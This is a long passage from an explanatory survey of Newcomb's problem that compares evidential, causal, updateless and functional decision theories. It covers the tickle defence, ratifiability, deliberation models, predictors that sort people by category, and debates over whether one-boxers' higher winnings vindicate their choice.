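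Part of UDT's appeal is that it makes threats credible. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. He steals something small. Carrying out the threat would now take effort and gain her nothing, so under standard game theory, which assumes CDT, she should let it go, and Bob could have foreseen that. Under UDT, she should carry it out, as long as people who carry out such threats rarely get robbed.

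A difficulty for this view is that the other agent can choose a policy too. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness doesn't solve most problems, and the game of chicken illustrates why. Two drivers race toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If you are committed to driving straight and the other driver can foresee it, he does best to swerve. But if you both commit before you know anything about each other, and both expect the other to give way, you will crash. You could avoid this by first finding out what the other driver is like and adjusting to it, but then he can exploit you by committing first. You have to decide which facts to respond to, and if you choose the best policy by your prior, that decision depends on whatever your prior happens to imply about him.

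Dai was aware that his theory left such questions open. The comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory* include a puzzle about two people who each design an AI. The AIs face some single-player problems, such as Newcomb's, and then play one prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. If the designers would both defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, it seems that they should also program their AIs to defect, even if this requires adding an exception to an updateless algorithm. After finding the mistake in UDT1, Dai suspected that agents with different goals might have no general way to reach a fair outcome just by reasoning about how their choices are linked, since such reasoning had failed even for two copies of one agent.

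### Reading the rule as a commitment

Some recent defenders of the policy view would give up the claim that it is a theory of rational choice. They recommend making a single, very general commitment as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes one box, much as FDT recommends. She can agree with Schwarz that each act is irrational considered by itself, and still do it out of loyalty to her earlier self.

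This removes much of the disagreement, but only if people can bind themselves just by making a resolution. Defenders point out that people sometimes get up early because they decided to the night before. But many people also turn off the alarm and go back to sleep, and a resolution would be much harder to keep in the bomb case.

Timing is also a problem, because a causalist gains nothing by committing herself after the forecast. The defenders answer that hardly anyone has had their mind modeled in enough detail for this to matter. That is true in real life, but in Newcomb's problem the Predictor has already examined you. If you never made the commitment, you have a reason to take just one box only if you should act as you *would* have committed yourself to act. These defenders hoped to avoid relying on that claim.

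### Learning agents in Newcomb's problem

Computer scientists have begun to build agents for environments that respond to an agent's policy. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which acts earn the most, tends to go wrong there. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), James Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that learners who estimate the value of each act can settle only on ratifiable policies, and sometimes don't settle at all. One-boxing isn't ratifiable. If a learner nearly always takes one box, the Predictor nearly always fills it, and whenever the learner tries taking both, it gets the extra money. Its estimate of the value of taking both therefore becomes the higher one, but by the time it takes both regularly, the box is usually empty.

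Aryal and colleagues built an agent on a different theory, infra-Bayesianism, which is meant for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to include the real world. Where such an agent can't sensibly assign probabilities, it considers a set of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best worst case. They tested it on a small Newcomb problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. A Predictor with accuracy α reads p and fills the box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average reward is therefore

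10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p),

which rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below it. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent did what this formula recommends, taking one box above 0.55 and both below it.

The agent didn't need to learn this, because Aryal and colleagues had told it the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy. Its worst-case reasoning played no part, since it had nothing to be uncertain about. Any program that compared policies by their average reward would have done as well, including one based on updateless EDT. The result shows that the program can handle a reward that depends on its policy, but not that an agent could discover from experience that something is reading its policy.

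The way the agent updates is more relevant to the dispute about policies. An ordinary Bayesian agent discards the possibilities that an observation rules out. The infra-Bayesian agent also stops expecting them, but it records what they were worth and adds that amount to the value of the policy it is considering. Aryal and colleagues didn't test the agent on counterfactual mugging, but its method is easy to apply to Dai's figures. After the coin lands heads, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $0 for heads plus a recorded 0.5 × $10,100 for tails, or $5,050. A policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $100 plus a recorded 0.5 × $100, or $100, so the agent pays even though it knows that the coin landed heads.

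## Does the choice remain evidence for someone who knows her own reasons?

Suppose that 90% of the other people who took one box found a million dollars in it. Whether you should expect the same depends on what else you know. You may have already noticed something about yourself that leaves your choice with no further evidence to add about the prediction. In that case, EDT recommends taking both boxes, just as CDT does. Some evidentialists have tried to show that this is always true for a clear-headed chooser. Other philosophers doubt that anyone could face a genuine Newcomb problem.

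### An urge that reveals the lesion

A fact T screens off an act A from a state S if A is no evidence about S for someone who already knows T. In symbols, P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

In the earlier smoking lesion example, smoking was worth 1 and cancer −10, and the chance of cancer was 80% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers. Those percentages could arise in a population of 1,000 people, 500 of whom have the lesion. All 500 feel an urge to smoke and later get cancer, while the other 500 neither feel the urge nor get cancer.

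| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| **Lesion, urge and cancer** | 400 | 100 |
| **No lesion, urge or cancer** | 100 | 400 |

Someone who knows only these totals sees that 400 of the 500 smokers get cancer. The EDT value of smoking is then 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7 and that of not smoking is −2, so EDT recommends not smoking. But suppose she notices that she has the urge. She is then in the top row, where everyone gets cancer, so smoking is worth −9 and not smoking −10. If she notices that she has no urge, smoking is worth 1 and not smoking 0. Either way, EDT now recommends smoking.

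The urge doesn't have to be a perfect sign of the lesion. Suppose that half of people have the lesion, that 90% of them feel the urge, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that only the urge affects whether people smoke. Someone who feels the urge then has a 90% chance of having the lesion, whether or not she smokes. But if the lesion also made people smoke in some way they couldn't feel, smoking would still be evidence that she had it.

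### Eells's tickle defense

In the early 1980s Ellery Eells tried to extend this treatment to every Newcomb-like problem. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) introduces the idea with a chooser who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the Predictor has filled the box. The tickle would screen off her choice from the box's contents. Nobody expects such a tickle, but Eells thought that a self-aware chooser always has a substitute, a "metatickle", in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. On his account, the forecast and her choice must have a common cause, and if she is rational, that cause can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows these, her choice is no further evidence about the common cause or, therefore, about the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

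Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the argument in symbols. Let A be the act, S the state, C the common cause, and T the metatickle. Eells's premise is that P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C), so someone with given beliefs and desires is equally likely to do A with or without the common cause. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(C | A & T) = P(C | T). S is connected with A only through C, so P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

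The argument is valid, but its premise is doubtful in Newcomb's problem. Everyone wants money and knows the rules, and as Neal points out, these shared beliefs and desires can't explain why some people take one box and others take two. The difference has to come from the decision rules they use or how well they apply them. A Predictor who can detect that difference can forecast the choices of people who know exactly what they want.

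Eells denied that a common cause could work this way, because he thought that rationality settles which decision rule a person uses. Ahmed objected separately that if the lesion causes smoking, it must also cause smoking among people who have never heard that smoking is a sign of it, and a preference for CDT over EDT wouldn't have that effect. Neal answers Ahmed by imagining a population in which everyone has heard this. He answers Eells by pointing out that careful people have used opposing decision rules for decades, so many of them must be mistaken. This reply seems decisive, because Eells's argument assumes that everyone has already solved Newcomb's problem and so can't help someone who is still working on it.

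Lewis granted that the tickle defense succeeds for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind. But he thought that decision theory should also advise people who can't tell how strong their desires are until they act, or whose desires aren't the only influence on their choices. Huttegger replies that to compare the theories fairly, we should look at how each one serves an agent who can use it. That is sensible, but it leaves open what EDT recommends to most actual people.

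### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey tried to make EDT recommend two-boxing without mentioning common causes. He proposed that you judge acts by the probabilities you expect to have when you finish deliberating, and that you make a decision only if it is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by those probabilities.

Suppose you have decided to take one box and the Predictor is right 90% of the time. You should be 90% confident that the box is full. If you then reach for both boxes by mistake, the box is still 90% likely to be full, provided that the Predictor forecast your decision and the slip is no evidence about that forecast. Carrying out your decision therefore has an expected value of $900,000, while taking both boxes has an expected value of $901,000. If you have instead decided to take both, the box is 10% likely to be full, and the expected values are $101,000 for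 taking both and $100,000 for taking one. Only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable, meaning that carrying it out has the highest expected value once you have made it.

In this calculation the decision screens off the act. That works if the Predictor foresees decisions but not slips. If the Predictor also foresees last-second changes of mind, he will have left the box empty for anyone who was going to take both, and one-boxing is then the ratifiable choice. An evidentialist can also ask why she should want a ratifiable decision, since she can see before she decides that deciding on one box would be evidence of a million dollars and deciding on both would be evidence of an empty box.

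### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in much detail how a chooser comes to know her final attitudes. Skyrms applied his model of gradual deliberation, with evidential values in place of causal ones, and found that deliberation need not end in two-boxing. Let g be the probability of the million given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. One-boxing's evidential value exceeds two-boxing's by $1,000,000 × g − $1,000, which is positive whenever g is above 0.001. To represent Eells's idea, Skyrms let g shrink to zero as the chooser becomes certain which act she will choose.

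For example, let x be her probability of two-boxing and let g be 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided. She starts moving toward taking one box. As x falls to about 0.0003, g falls to 0.001, where the two acts are equally good. She stays there, about 99.97% sure that she will take one box, because a small move toward either act makes the other look better. Skyrms described such a person as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts." She ends up certain to take both boxes only if she was about 99.97% sure of it at the start.

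Eells responded by giving the chooser an urgent wish to reach a decision. Huttegger objects that impatience is not part of EDT, and changes a different assumption. In his model, g shrinks as the chooser learns about her own attitudes, however sure or unsure she is of what she will do. She may still move toward one-boxing at first. But g keeps shrinking even when the two acts are equally good, because she still has something to learn as long as her act is evidence about the box. When g drops below 0.001, two-boxing becomes the better act. She then moves toward it and ends up certain to take both boxes, wherever she began.

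The model removes Skyrms's obstacle, but it assumes that the gap g shrinks almost to nothing, which is most of what Eells needed to show. With these prizes, a gap of only 0.2 percentage points would leave one-boxing $1,000 ahead. Huttegger accepts that deliberation may not close the gap for a chooser who thinks the Predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. He says she doesn't regard herself as acting with integrity, meaning that she doesn't expect her choice to come purely from her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. He treats this as a special case, but the original story describes something close to it, a Predictor who knows choosers better than they know themselves.

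The gap may also close for a reason that gives two-boxers little comfort. In one version of the model, the chooser becomes certain that she will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty, so her act gives her no new evidence about what is in it.

Khan accepts the result for Newcomb's problem but finds that it doesn't extend to Death in Damascus. In her version, survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. Let a be the probability that Death will be in Aleppo if the traveler stays in Damascus, and b the probability that he will be there if she flees. Staying is worth 10a and fleeing is worth 9 − 10b, so staying is better when a + b is above 0.9. Huttegger's chooser gradually makes the two probabilities equal. This is enough in Newcomb's problem, where the better act depends on the difference between them, but in Death in Damascus it depends on their sum, which may not change.

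If a and b approach each other at the same speed, for instance, their sum stays constant. If Death is right 99% of the time, the sum starts at 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and the traveler becomes certain to stay. A causalist who deliberates to equilibrium instead ends up with a probability of fleeing a little under one half. An evidentialist could reach the same point only if her beliefs and inclinations changed at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan finds such assumptions questionable and the resulting agreement forced.

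### Can you have a probability for your own choice?

These models all give the chooser a probability for her own act. Wolfgang Spohn, in 1977, and later Isaac Levi denied that she can have one while still deliberating. Others, including Alan Hájek in 2016, have defended such probabilities. If Spohn and Levi were right, the models of Skyrms and Huttegger could never start, and neither could the causalist's repair for Death in Damascus, in which the man updates on his own leanings.

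But their claim alone wouldn't stop a choice from being evidence. A doctor can know how likely a patient is to recover after an operation without having any idea whether he will agree to it. Similarly, you can think the box is probably full if you take only that box, without estimating how likely you are to do so. You would have to treat the conditional probability as basic, because the usual definition, P(S & A) / P(A), requires a probability for the act.

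Frank Ramsey went further, holding that from your own point of view your present choice is never evidence about the past, though it may be evidence for other people, or for you later. If he was right, EDT would always recommend taking both boxes. His claim is hard to reconcile with the Predictor's record. Everyone in that record once had to deliberate and could have said the same of their own choice, yet the one-boxers usually found the million and the two-boxers usually didn't.

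### Doubts that the problem can exist

J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything the story naturally suggests. He also thought it pointless to ask what you should do if your earlier character already determines what you will do. Ahmed defends one-boxing but calls the problem science fiction that no real person will ever face. José Luis Bermúdez examined the real-life examples others had proposed and concluded in 2018 that none qualifies. Neal quotes Bermúdez's challenge to describe a Newcomb problem in full and explain how a rational chooser could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires.

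Other critics, like Levi when he complains about the Predictor's overall success rate, say that the problem is underspecified. Wolpert and Benford (2009), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. One-boxers calculate the joint probability of a choice and a forecast as P(choice) × P(forecast | choice). They set P(choice), and the Predictor's skill determines P(forecast | choice). Two-boxers calculate it as P(forecast) × P(choice | forecast), and assume they can choose with the same probabilities whatever the forecast was.

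According to Wolpert and Benford, each game has a clear answer, but the story can't describe both games. If you are equally likely to take one box or two regardless of the forecast, the forecast will be right half the time, not 90%. A 2010 version of the paper makes this point with two networks of variables, which can imply inconsistent probabilities when combined.

Neal replies that two-boxers describe a game that leaves out the Predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. He is right that causalists don't need to leave it out, since Lewis's use of unconditional credences doesn't stop a chooser from believing that her choice and the forecast are correlated.

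In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment that came fairly close to a real Newcomb problem. Forty people first answered a few dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program from MIT had used their answers to predict one last choice, which was whether to take only a box that might hold 250 points or to take a second box holding 20 as well. The experimenters also said that 92% of people who took one box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. Of the forty participants, 65% took one box.

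The program didn't exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar. But Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule after seeing the same 40 people's choices. Still, with these prizes EDT favors one-boxing at any reliability above 54%.

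### Predicting people from their categories

To meet Bermúdez's challenge, Neal first states what the chooser has to believe. Given either act, her estimate of the probability that the forecast is correct must stay at R whatever else she knows while deliberating, including that she lives in Paris, hated her decision theory course and feels an initial pull toward one box. If this condition holds, nothing she knows screens off her choice from the forecast.

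His Predictor needs no future technology. It sorts people into categories and predicts each person's choice from how often people in her category take one box. Four yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone was born in North America or has taken a philosophy course, give 16 categories. It would be a strange coincidence if one-boxing were equally common in all of them.

One of his examples has two categories. Category 1 contains 80% of people, and 5% of them take one box. Category 2 contains the other 20%, and 55% of them take one box. If the Predictor always forecasts the more common choice in each category, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally reliable about both, it can forecast one-boxing for everyone in category 2 and for a random 13.9% of people in category 1. R is then 77%.

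The Predictor has to lie to get its data, because people may choose differently in a real game than they say they would in a hypothetical one. It convinces a large sample of people that they face a Predictor with a proven record, and watches what they choose. If the results don't let it predict as accurately as it advertised, it tries again with new people and a lower figure, until it can achieve the accuracy it advertises.

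If you know that you are in category 2 and how the Predictor treats that category, you know that the box is full. Your choice tells you nothing, and even EDT recommends taking both. But if you don't know your category, your choice is evidence about it. Category 2 contains only 20% of people but 73.3% of one-boxers. The probability that the box is full, given that you take only that box, is therefore

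0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 ≈ 0.77.

A similar calculation gives a probability of 0.77 that the opaque box is empty if you take both boxes. One-boxing has an evidential value of $770,000, and two-boxing $231,000.

You could easily not know your category if it depended on gene variants or brain volume, though not if it depended on age or height. Neal shows that even if you know your category, your choice is evidence about how people in it choose, as long as you had little idea of that beforehand. If nothing you know distinguishes one category from another, your estimate stays exactly at R.

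Neal considers private knowledge the biggest threat to his condition, since every chooser knows a great deal about herself that the Predictor doesn't. In one example with R at 0.7, someone with a private trait shared by only a fifth of people should lower her estimate to about 0.56. In his most lopsided example, the chooser belongs to a small category and has definite opinions about how people in it choose. She should think the box 77% likely to be full if she takes one box and 71% likely if she takes both. The condition clearly fails for her, but EDT still recommends one box, since a six-point increase in the chance of a million dollars is worth far more than $1,000. So the dispute between EDT and CDT can arise under weaker conditions than the one he set. His calculations support his claim that such a game is easy to imagine without any fantastic elements, though he doesn't claim that anyone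 will ever run one.

### The philosophy student on the game show

A Predictor can also spoil the problem by relying on the category a player belongs to. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, describe a game show with an oracle, Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. A single parent takes one box and wins the million while a group of philosophy students scoff at her. One of their classmates plays next. Cassandra had asked this student only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

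Viger and colleagues favor one-boxing, but Neal points out that the student can work out before she chooses that the box is empty. She knows what Cassandra asked and how philosophy students choose, so her choice gives her no further evidence. A follower of EDT in her place would also take both boxes, since taking only that box would leave her with nothing.

To repair the story, he suggests that she has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and doesn't know what her fellow students think about the problem. If she sees herself as a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence about what such students do, and so about Cassandra's forecast. But she may think her unusual background makes her a poor guide to the others, which would weaken that evidence again.

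Viger and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on this story. They say a rational person's beliefs, intentions and choices fit together over time, so her final choice is part of a process that began before the interview. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who won't follow through can't hit the ball well. Unlike a golfer in mid-swing, however, a chooser has as long as she likes to reconsider. Neal objects that people do sometimes rethink and reverse a long-held view.

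### When nobody has examined you

Viger and colleagues agree with two-boxers about one variation. If a contestant falls ill after her interview and a friend takes her place, the friend should take both boxes, because Cassandra never interviewed the friend and the friend's choice is independent of the forecast. But Neal describes an impersonal version of the problem in which a choice is evidence about the box even though nobody has examined the chooser.

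In this version, the Predictor estimates the proportion of one-boxers in a population by observing a sample of other people. If most people would take one box, it fills everyone's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Suppose you know that the proportion is either 80% or 20%, and you think the two equally likely. If you see yourself as a typical member of the population, the probability that most people would take one box, given that you do, is

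(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If you take both boxes, the same reasoning makes it 80% likely that most people would too. Your choice is evidence about what most people would do, just as one randomly chosen voter's answer is evidence about an election. EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

Neal thinks you should still take both boxes, and that this is easier to see here than in the usual problem. Everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers around them. Your choice resembles other people's because you share some influences with them. In Toronto these might include the climate, genes common in old local families, or a book that many people bought at the same shop. You can't list them all, but none of them gives your choice any effect on the box. He compares you to the smoker whose lesion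 works through her decision rule, and who wouldn't protect herself by giving up the pleasure of smoking. He attributes one-boxing here to what Shafir and Tversky call quasi-magical thinking, which they found in people uncertain about their situation.

An evidentialist can accept the facts and reject the conclusion. Imagine many towns of equal size. Half have 80% one-boxers and full boxes, and the other half have 20% one-boxers and empty boxes. Within each town, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. Across all the towns, however, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live in towns with full boxes. The evidentialist doesn't know which kind of town she lives in, so she goes by the overall averages.

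She can also resist the comparison with smoking. In the ordinary lesion case, she smokes because she has already learned the bad news from her urge. If the lesion works through her decision rule, she has no such evidence beforehand, and she can consistently refrain. Neal suspects that people who say one should smoke are relying on causation, and that the tickle defense is a later attempt to remove it from their reasoning. He may be right about most people, but an evidentialist who does rely on the urge is not inconsistent.

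Her position is harder to defend if she can find out what her neighbors chose. Suppose she asks six people at random and all of them took both boxes. The probability that her box is full is then about 0.00098 if she takes one box and 0.00006 if she takes both. The difference is worth only about $915, so EDT recommends taking both. If all six took one box, the difference is again about $915, and the recommendation is the same. With a large enough sample, she can be almost certain in advance that EDT will recommend two-boxing once she has the answers, whatever they are. Yet until she asks, EDT recommends taking one box. She can reply, as Ahmed did about the gene test, that her choice is evidence before she asks and hardly any evidence afterward. A causalist will see no reason for her to wait for the answers before taking both boxes.

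## Does earning more show that a way of deciding is right?

One-boxers usually leave with far more money than two-boxers, and both sides know this before anyone chooses. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The taunt seems to offer a way to test decision theories by their results instead of by intuitions about what counts as a reason.

### Two ways to compare the winnings

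Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend the taunt as a serious argument. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that it does.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT tells anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to take the foreseeably worse option.

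Ahmed and Price conclude that if everyone knows all this, it is rational to take one box.

Causalists accept the averages but sort the players differently. Suppose 1,000 people play, half of them take one box, and the Predictor is right about 90% of each half:

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque box full** | 450 people, $1,000,000 each | 50 people, $1,001,000 each |
| **Opaque box empty** | 50 people, nothing | 450 people, $1,000 each |
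| **Average** | $900,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers are $799,000 ahead on average. But two-boxers are $1,000 ahead among people with a full box, and also among people with an empty one. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about which comparison shows who chose well.

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz defends comparing people whose boxes have the same contents. A one-boxer who leaves with a million could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum. Most two-boxers could choose between $1,000 and nothing, and took the $1,000. People who fly first class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. Ahmed agrees that two-boxing is best given what is in the box, but he thinks this is irrelevant because people who consider such facts consistently do worse than people who ignore them.

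Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, supports the causalist with a variant called Bluecomb. Yesterday an observer put the million in the opaque box only if she judged that you had blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and everyone else takes both, the one-boxers get rich, though each of them would have done better to take both. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem differs only in that the Predictor might look for some feature of your brain rather than your eye color.

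An evidentialist can reply that in Bluecomb you know the color of your eyes, so your choice gives you no new evidence about the box, while in Newcomb's problem you don't know what the Predictor found in your brain. Wells notes that EDT recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb. The case does show that higher average earnings aren't enough to make a choice rational, but the evidentialist relies only on the average among people who know what she knows.

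In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed calls the causalist's reply the opportunity defense, because it says that two-boxers who got $1,000 never had the opportunity to get more. He argues against it using examples devised by Harry Frankfurt, in which someone stands ready to make you do something if you are about to do otherwise, but you do it on your own and he never intervenes. Ahmed argues that philosophers who say you had no opportunity to do otherwise in these cases can't use the opportunity defense. A causalist can escape this argument by saying that you did have the opportunity.

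### Does the Predictor reward irrationality?

Gibbard and Harper instead took the one-boxers' wealth to show that if someone is good at predicting behavior and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agreed that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", but preferred to say that the Predictor *pre*-rewards irrationality, since the irrational act doesn't cause the reward. James Joyce defended Gibbard and Harper's reply in 1999.

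Lewis wanted one-boxers to accept at least the general point that a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turned out to be, but he found that they don't have to. A Predictor could announce that she leaves the million only for people she expects to make the choice that evidential decision theory (EDT) forbids.

- If EDT forbids one-boxing, then one-boxing is an almost sure sign of the million, and so EDT recommends it.
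- If EDT forbids two-boxing, then two-boxing is an almost sure sign of the million, and so EDT recommends that.
- If EDT forbids neither, she never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then $1,000 better, and so EDT forbids one-boxing after all.

Every case ends in contradiction, so this Predictor can't exist. Unless the reward comes as a surprise, an evidentialist never has to admit, when she chooses, that the option she considers irrational will make her richer. Lewis called the result a standoff because one-boxers and two-boxers can disagree about whether the two-boxers' poverty proves anything without either side being inconsistent.

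Causalists accept that binding yourself in advance is worthwhile, but they can judge the act separately from the preparation for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causalist can admit that a two-boxer didn't prepare rationally and still call her act conditionally rational, meaning rational given her situation, whatever mistakes she made earlier. *Can you control the past?* gives the two-boxer another reply, which is that with powerful superintelligences around, it can be rational to turn yourself into almost anything. The benefit of having a disposition would then be weak evidence about whether the acts it produces are rational. Defenders of the policy view reject this separation between act and preparation, but the winnings alone don't show that they are right to do so.

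### What makes a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people who follow a bad theory can do well in some problems. Their example is a rule that always picks the act that comes first in the alphabet. Its followers will do very well if a reliable predictor rewards the people who use it and punishes everyone else, but this is no reason to adopt the rule.

They think Newcomb's problem is different because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons. In their words, the Predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers." They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. They say no theory can do best in every problem, but they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

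Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also denies that the Predictor rewards irrationality as such. If one-boxing is irrational, irrational people end up richer, and he thinks causalists should accept this. He agrees that some tests are irrelevant. We would learn no more about CDT from a demon who kills its followers than about a flu drug from a trial in which someone poisoned all the patients who took it.

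Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out a gap in the definition of fairness. Suppose a player loses a game by making the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses this game, while followers of other theories may win. The game seems unfair to her, although it penalizes acts and not theories. Comparing her with a causalist would require giving him a matching game against his own copy, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to construct such matches.

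A bigger problem is that the phrase "depends only on her behavior" is ambiguous. Schwarz asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* what kind of dependence this means. If evidential dependence counts, he says, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causalist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair at all, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. So we can't use fairness to choose between the theories without first deciding which kind of dependence matters, and that is what the theories disagree about.

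### Cases in which evidentialists end up poorer

Average returns can also count against EDT. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win.

EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox whether you hear that you will win or that you will lose, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. But the Red Sox lose 90% of their games, so followers of EDT lose an average of 70 cents a game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1). Schwarz says that CDT recommends betting on the Yankees, which gains an average of 70 cents a game.

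Ahmed and Price reply that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong group of bets. People who bet on the Red Sox get more among those who hear that they will win, and lose less among those who hear that they will lose. But the evidentialist is then defending herself as the two-boxer does, by answering that she does better within each group although she does worse overall. She groups people by what they know, while the two-boxer groups them by what they can't affect. Schwarz objects that "foreseeably better" now just means better by EDT's own formula, given the chooser's evidence, so the argument for EDT has EDT as a premise.

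Wells looked for a case in which followers of both theories have the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or, for no good reason, pay $3,000 for it. A Predictor has forecast which you will do and set a light:

| | Forecast: you take it for free | Forecast: you pay |
|---|---|---|
| **The box holds the check** | On | On or off at random |
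| **The box holds the bill** | On or off at random | Off |

You may look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.

Suppose that the Predictor is never wrong and that an evidentialist sees the light on. If she pays for the box, it must hold the check, so she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, there is a one-in-three chance of the bill, and her expected gain is only about $2,667, so she pays. With the light off, she loses about $3,667 on average if she pays and $4,000 for certain if she takes the box for free, so she pays again.

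She can foresee that if she looks, she will pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average. By her standards, she does better to pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box for free, which loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Both have an even chance of getting the check.

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells's example doesn't describe any one decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer. He identified four decision problems that the example could describe, and argued that followers of EDT do at least as well as causalists in each. According to Weatherson, he also objected that the comparison isn't like for like, because each chooser knows which theory she will be using when she sees the light. Weatherson answers that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where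 an evidentialist expects a full box and a causalist an empty one.

Weatherson's own game avoids this complaint. The chooser sees how a fair coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". A Predictor, who has already foreseen her whole strategy, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. If the announcement tells it nothing, or surprises it, it guesses at random. The chooser gets:

| | The Predictor guesses heads | The Predictor guesses tails |
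|---|---|---|
| **Heads, and she says "Up"** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, and she says "Down"** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, and she says "Up"** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, and she says "Down"** | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" on heads. On tails, an evidentialist reasons that if she says "Down", the Predictor will have foreseen it and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she says "Up", it will have foreseen that she always says "Up" and will guess at random, which gives her 34 on average. She therefore says "Down". But with this strategy, the Predictor also knows when the coin has landed heads, so she gets only 40 then and averages 42 overall.

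Gallow's version of CDT scores each option by its lead over the alternative, which gives "Up" 12 (34 − 22) and "Down" 4 (44 − 40). So its followers always say "Up", the Predictor always guesses at random, and the followers average 127.

The two theories disagree only about what to say on tails, but the large gap between their averages comes from the 400, which the chooser can win only on heads. If the 400 were less than 60, EDT would have the higher average, although neither theory's reasoning on tails would change. Weatherson argues only that EDT's defenders can't coherently appeal to average returns, not that EDT itself is wrong. He leaves open whether people who evaluate whole policies can make that appeal. They would at least choose correctly in this game, because always saying "Up" is the best plan before the coin lands.

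### Greene's experiments

Greene thinks that average returns matter but that they don't vindicate EDT, because its success doesn't generalize. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT and followers of CDT both tend not to get the million. He calls a theory "success-first" if its purpose is to connect rationality more closely with success, and he wants one whose followers get rich in both the standard and transparent versions. To find it, he proposes testing theories as a pharmacologist tests drugs, but with thought experiments. We start with the agent's beliefs, suppose that they match the real chances, and work out the average results.

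What we find depends on what we vary:

- If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more in both versions.
- If we vary the act but let the forecast vary with it, as an evidentialist would, one-boxing earns more when the box is opaque and two-boxing earns more when it is transparent.
- If we vary the decision theory, starting before the forecast, theories that recommend one-boxing earn more in both versions.

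In the smoking lesion, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so a success-first theory should recommend smoking.

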